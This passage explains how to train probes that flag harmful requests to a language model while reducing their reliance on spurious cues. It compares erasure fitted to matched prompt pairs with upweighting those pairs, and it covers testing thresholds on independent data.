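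When matched pairs are scarce, fitting an eraser to them can reduce the probe's reliance on the cue much more than adding them to the training data. Suppose a developer has 9,000 ordinary prompts in which the cue and harm have a correlation of 0.8. Adding 1,000 prompts from matched pairs lowers the correlation only to 0.72. If the two shifts are perpendicular and equally long, as in the earlier worked example, a mean-difference probe would then give the cue 0.72 times as much weight as harm, down from 0.8. Counting each paired prompt nine times would lower this to 0.4. If the developer instead fits the eraser to the 1,000 paired prompts and trains the probe on all 10,000, the weight on the cue drops to about zero.

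Erasure works only for the words the developer chooses. A format cue in the 9,000 ordinary prompts would keep nearly all its influence, so giving the pairs extra weight in training may still be worthwhile.

The final test should use pairs from a different source. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts written to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold set on one dataset didn't work well on another, so a developer should reset it using prompts from the probe's actual users.
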